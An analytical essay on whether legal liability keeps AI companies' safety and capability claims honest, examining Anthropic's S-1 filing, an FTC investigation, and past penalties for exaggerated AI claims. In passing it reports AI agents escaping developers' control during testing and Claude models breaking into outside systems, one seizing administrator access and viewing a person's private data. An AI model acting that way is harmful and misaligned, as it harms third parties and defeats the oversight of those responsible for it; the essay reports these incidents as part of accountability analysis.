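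The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, not SB 53, although this looks like the sort of case SB 53 was written for. SB 53 may still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, so plaintiffs can sue under it over violations of other statutes. No one seems to have sued directly under SB 53's ban by early December 2026.

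Money could be one reason for choosing the older Unfair Competition Law. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a judge may count each misleading communication separately. Johnson & Johnson ended up owing about $302 million in a California case over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The older law also doesn't require the statement to concern a catastrophe.

According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If accurate, this is a useful fact from the lawsuit, but "lost control" may be the state's phrase, and it could cover anything from a trivial slip to a serious break-in. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, so even an official with the power to demand records doesn't always get them quickly.

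### Four cases over exaggerated AI claims

Regulators have punished companies for exaggerating what their AI could do, mostly in cases where the evidence was easy to get.

| Company and claim | Evidence against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Workado said its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate | Independent tests found 53% accuracy on general text | A 2025 FTC order to stop unsupported claims and notify customers, with no fine |
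| DoNotPay sold "the world's first robot lawyer" | It hadn't tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer | $193,000 and an FTC order, made final in 2025 |
| Delphia, an investment adviser, said its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had never built that capability | $225,000 to the SEC in 2024 |
| Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The SEC found that the claim was false | $175,000 to the SEC in 2024 |

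Workado's claim failed a test that any outsider could have run. A detector that is right 53% of the time on two equally common kinds of text is hardly better than a coin toss. Delphia's claim did not match the company's own records, which SEC examiners can inspect because the SEC supervises investment advisers. Nobody has comparable routine access to AI developers' records.

DoNotPay and Global Predictions both claimed to be first, but the FTC's case against DoNotPay was about its use of the word "lawyer" rather than "first", and whether the service did what customers were paying for. Global Predictions is the closer parallel to Anthropic. SEC rules forbid investment advisers from advertising a material fact unless they reasonably expect to be able to prove it when the SEC asks. AI developers selling to the Pentagon have no such general duty to produce proof.

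All four were small companies, and the payments would be trivial for a frontier developer. Penalties can be much larger when a company misleads investors about safety. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing issued a press release calling the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC alleged that the company already knew of a safety problem in the plane's flight control software. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million, and its former chief executive paid $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The context made Boeing's statement a factual claim, though it sounds like puffery. Investigators could also check it against internal documents and the wreckage of two aircraft.

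### Which claims reached Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's S-1 is a useful test of its earlier claims because its directors and bankers had to accept liability for its contents. That liability applies to the version in effect when the shares went on sale. Anthropic filed the S-1 on 26 October and a second amendment on 10 November, so someone who relies on the October text could miss a change.

| Earlier claim | In the S-1 |
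|---|---|
| The espionage campaign was the first large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention | Repeated |
| Claude models broke into outside systems during tests | Repeated, with details |
| An independent trust oversees the company | Made more precise |
| Anthropic is willing to slow down for safety | Narrowed |
| It gave up several hundred million dollars by barring Chinese-owned firms | Not in published accounts |
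| It was the first frontier company on classified networks | Apparently not in published accounts |

The repetition of the cyberattack claim is evidence that Anthropic's lawyers thought they could defend it, but only mild evidence, because the claim is unlikely to affect the share price. An investor would lose little if someone found an earlier attack, and so would have little reason to sue.

The break-ins during tests could matter more. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that four models reached real systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password, took administrator control of another organization's system and viewed a person's private data. Almazora calls the incidents previously undisclosed, but they look like the four that Anthropic had announced by September. The S-1 adds liability for the details.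 For example, Anthropic says it notified everyone affected, which a single victim who heard nothing could disprove.

The S-1 made Anthropic's claim about oversight easier to check and a little less impressive. On the cover, Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as "intended to operate as an independent body" and says the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. It also discloses there that a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which readers of Anthropic's public descriptions of it might not have expected.

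The S-1 gives one concrete example of Anthropic slowing down. Almazora reports that Anthropic held off pre-training its next base model for more than a month while it improved protection against theft. The company warned that such pauses could delay revenue and help competitors. This makes it more credible that Anthropic has accepted some delay for security. But the S-1 can't confirm the delay Amodei announced on 30 November, because Anthropic had already sold its shares by then.

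Legal caution can make a company understate its intentions as well as its achievements. Mowshowitz also understood the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but would take the other steps in Amodei's September essay only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic postponed its next training run without waiting for other companies. If he read the filing correctly, Anthropic promised investors less restraint than it later showed.

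#### The claims that seem to be missing

The forgone revenue may be missing because Anthropic had grown enough by October 2026 to reasonably consider it too small to mention. Even $700 million would be only about 2% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. SEC staff accept 5% as a rough starting point for deciding whether a financial error is material, though they warn companies not to rely on it alone.

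Press coverage of the S-1 describes the Pentagon dispute at length but doesn't seem to mention Anthropic's claim to be first on classified networks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), for example, quotes a warning that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. The S-1 could still contain the claim, since journalists had little reason to report an old claim that was repeated. Searching the final prospectus for "classified", "National Laboratories" and "first" would settle this.

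If the claim is there, its exact wording will matter. "We were the first frontier AI company to deploy our models on classified networks" would commit Anthropic's directors to a statement that is doubtful on an ordinary reading. "We believe we were among the first" would weaken the claim. If the claim isn't there, Anthropic may have thought investors cared more about the Pentagon's current ban than about who arrived on classified networks in 2024.

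### What the FTC is investigating

The S-1 also discloses that in October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Almazora reports that the demand covers consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed only that the agency was looking into potential consumer protection violations at the two companies. The public record doesn't show that the agency suspects Anthropic of lying about safety.

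*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) provides the best clue that the investigation could cover safety claims. In demands that run to 50 pages for each company, the FTC asks for marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards. Investigators could use both to compare what a company advertised with what it did. But the FTC can also act against "unfair" practices that harm consumers without needing a false statement, and it may have requested the marketing materials routinely.

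On 26 October, the day the S-1 became public, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi writes that the focus on Anthropic seems to confirm the company's warning that the government would scrutinize it disproportionately. The evidence is mixed, since OpenAI received the same kind of document demand and people at other AI companies also had to testify. An accurate headline would be "FTC investigates Anthropic and OpenAI over possible harm to consumers". The demand for documents doesn't in itself make either company's safety claims less credible, because an investigation isn't a finding.

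### Does liability work without lawsuits?

Some people would say that the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of liability's effect, because the threat of a suit mostly changes what a company says before it publishes. Lawyers cut claims they can't support, and bankers ask for the documents behind the rest. Anthropic's record offers some evidence for this. Its complaint against the government made more modest claims than Amodei had, and its S-1 gives voting percentages where a press release might have praised the company's governance.

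But lawyers can also reduce a company's legal risk by making its claims vaguer. Investors sued Goldman Sachs in 2010 over statements such as "Integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business", made while the bank allegedly had serious conflicts of interest. An appeals court ended their class action in 2023, largely because the statements were too generic for the investors to show that they had affected the share price. Investors would find it at least as hard to sue over a statement like "Prudence over profit".

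About 94 pages of the S-1 describe what could go wrong, and these warnings also protect the company, because an investor who received a clear warning will struggle to claim that the company hid the risk. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the filing for containing little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for AI companies to produce a second prospectus for the public. Warnings in the past tense, such as "four models reached outside systems," are the most useful for checking facts because they can be false. A warning that "our models could escape" commits a company to almost nothing. But courts have let investors sue over warnings that presented something as a possibility when it had already happened. Facebook failed to stop such a case over the misuse of its users' data.

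A company's frank warnings can also be used against it in court. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including one in Anthropic's amended S-1 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. The groups agree that AI is dangerous, writing that "Defendants are not wrong", and use the warnings as evidence that the companies knew about the danger.

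A company that sees this might decide to say less. One objection to SB 53, raised in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that companies may avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The law partly prevents that by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and risk assessments, but they can still keep quiet in interviews and blog posts. Checkers could lose some of their best material if liability makes executives more careful.

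Liability is weakest for claims about classified work. Anyone who sued over the claim to be first would need records of what ran on secret networks, and the government can keep those records out of court. In a dispute over the A-12, a stealth aircraft that the Navy canceled in 1991, the Supreme Court ruled that secrecy prevented the courts from deciding one of the contractors' main arguments, and it left both sides roughly where they had been before the suit. Rivals know when their own systems began running on secret networks and can sue over false advertising, but they have reasons not to. Microsoft sells Anthropic's Claude, so it would be suing a business partner, and it would have to discuss its own classified work in court.

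Legal liability probably makes companies more careful about how they word specific statements in documents that lawyers have reviewed, such as a prospectus or a sworn declaration. There is much less reason to think it had that effect on Amodei's statement, which Anthropic published in the middle of a political fight.

The SEC's questions about Anthropic's S-1 may soon show how closely anyone checked the company's claims. The agency waits at least 20 business days after finishing a review to publish its staff's letters and the company's replies, so Anthropic's could appear from mid-December 2026. If the staff asked what supported the claim about the first large-scale cyberattack, the reply should show what evidence Anthropic offered, unless it obtained confidential treatment for that evidence.
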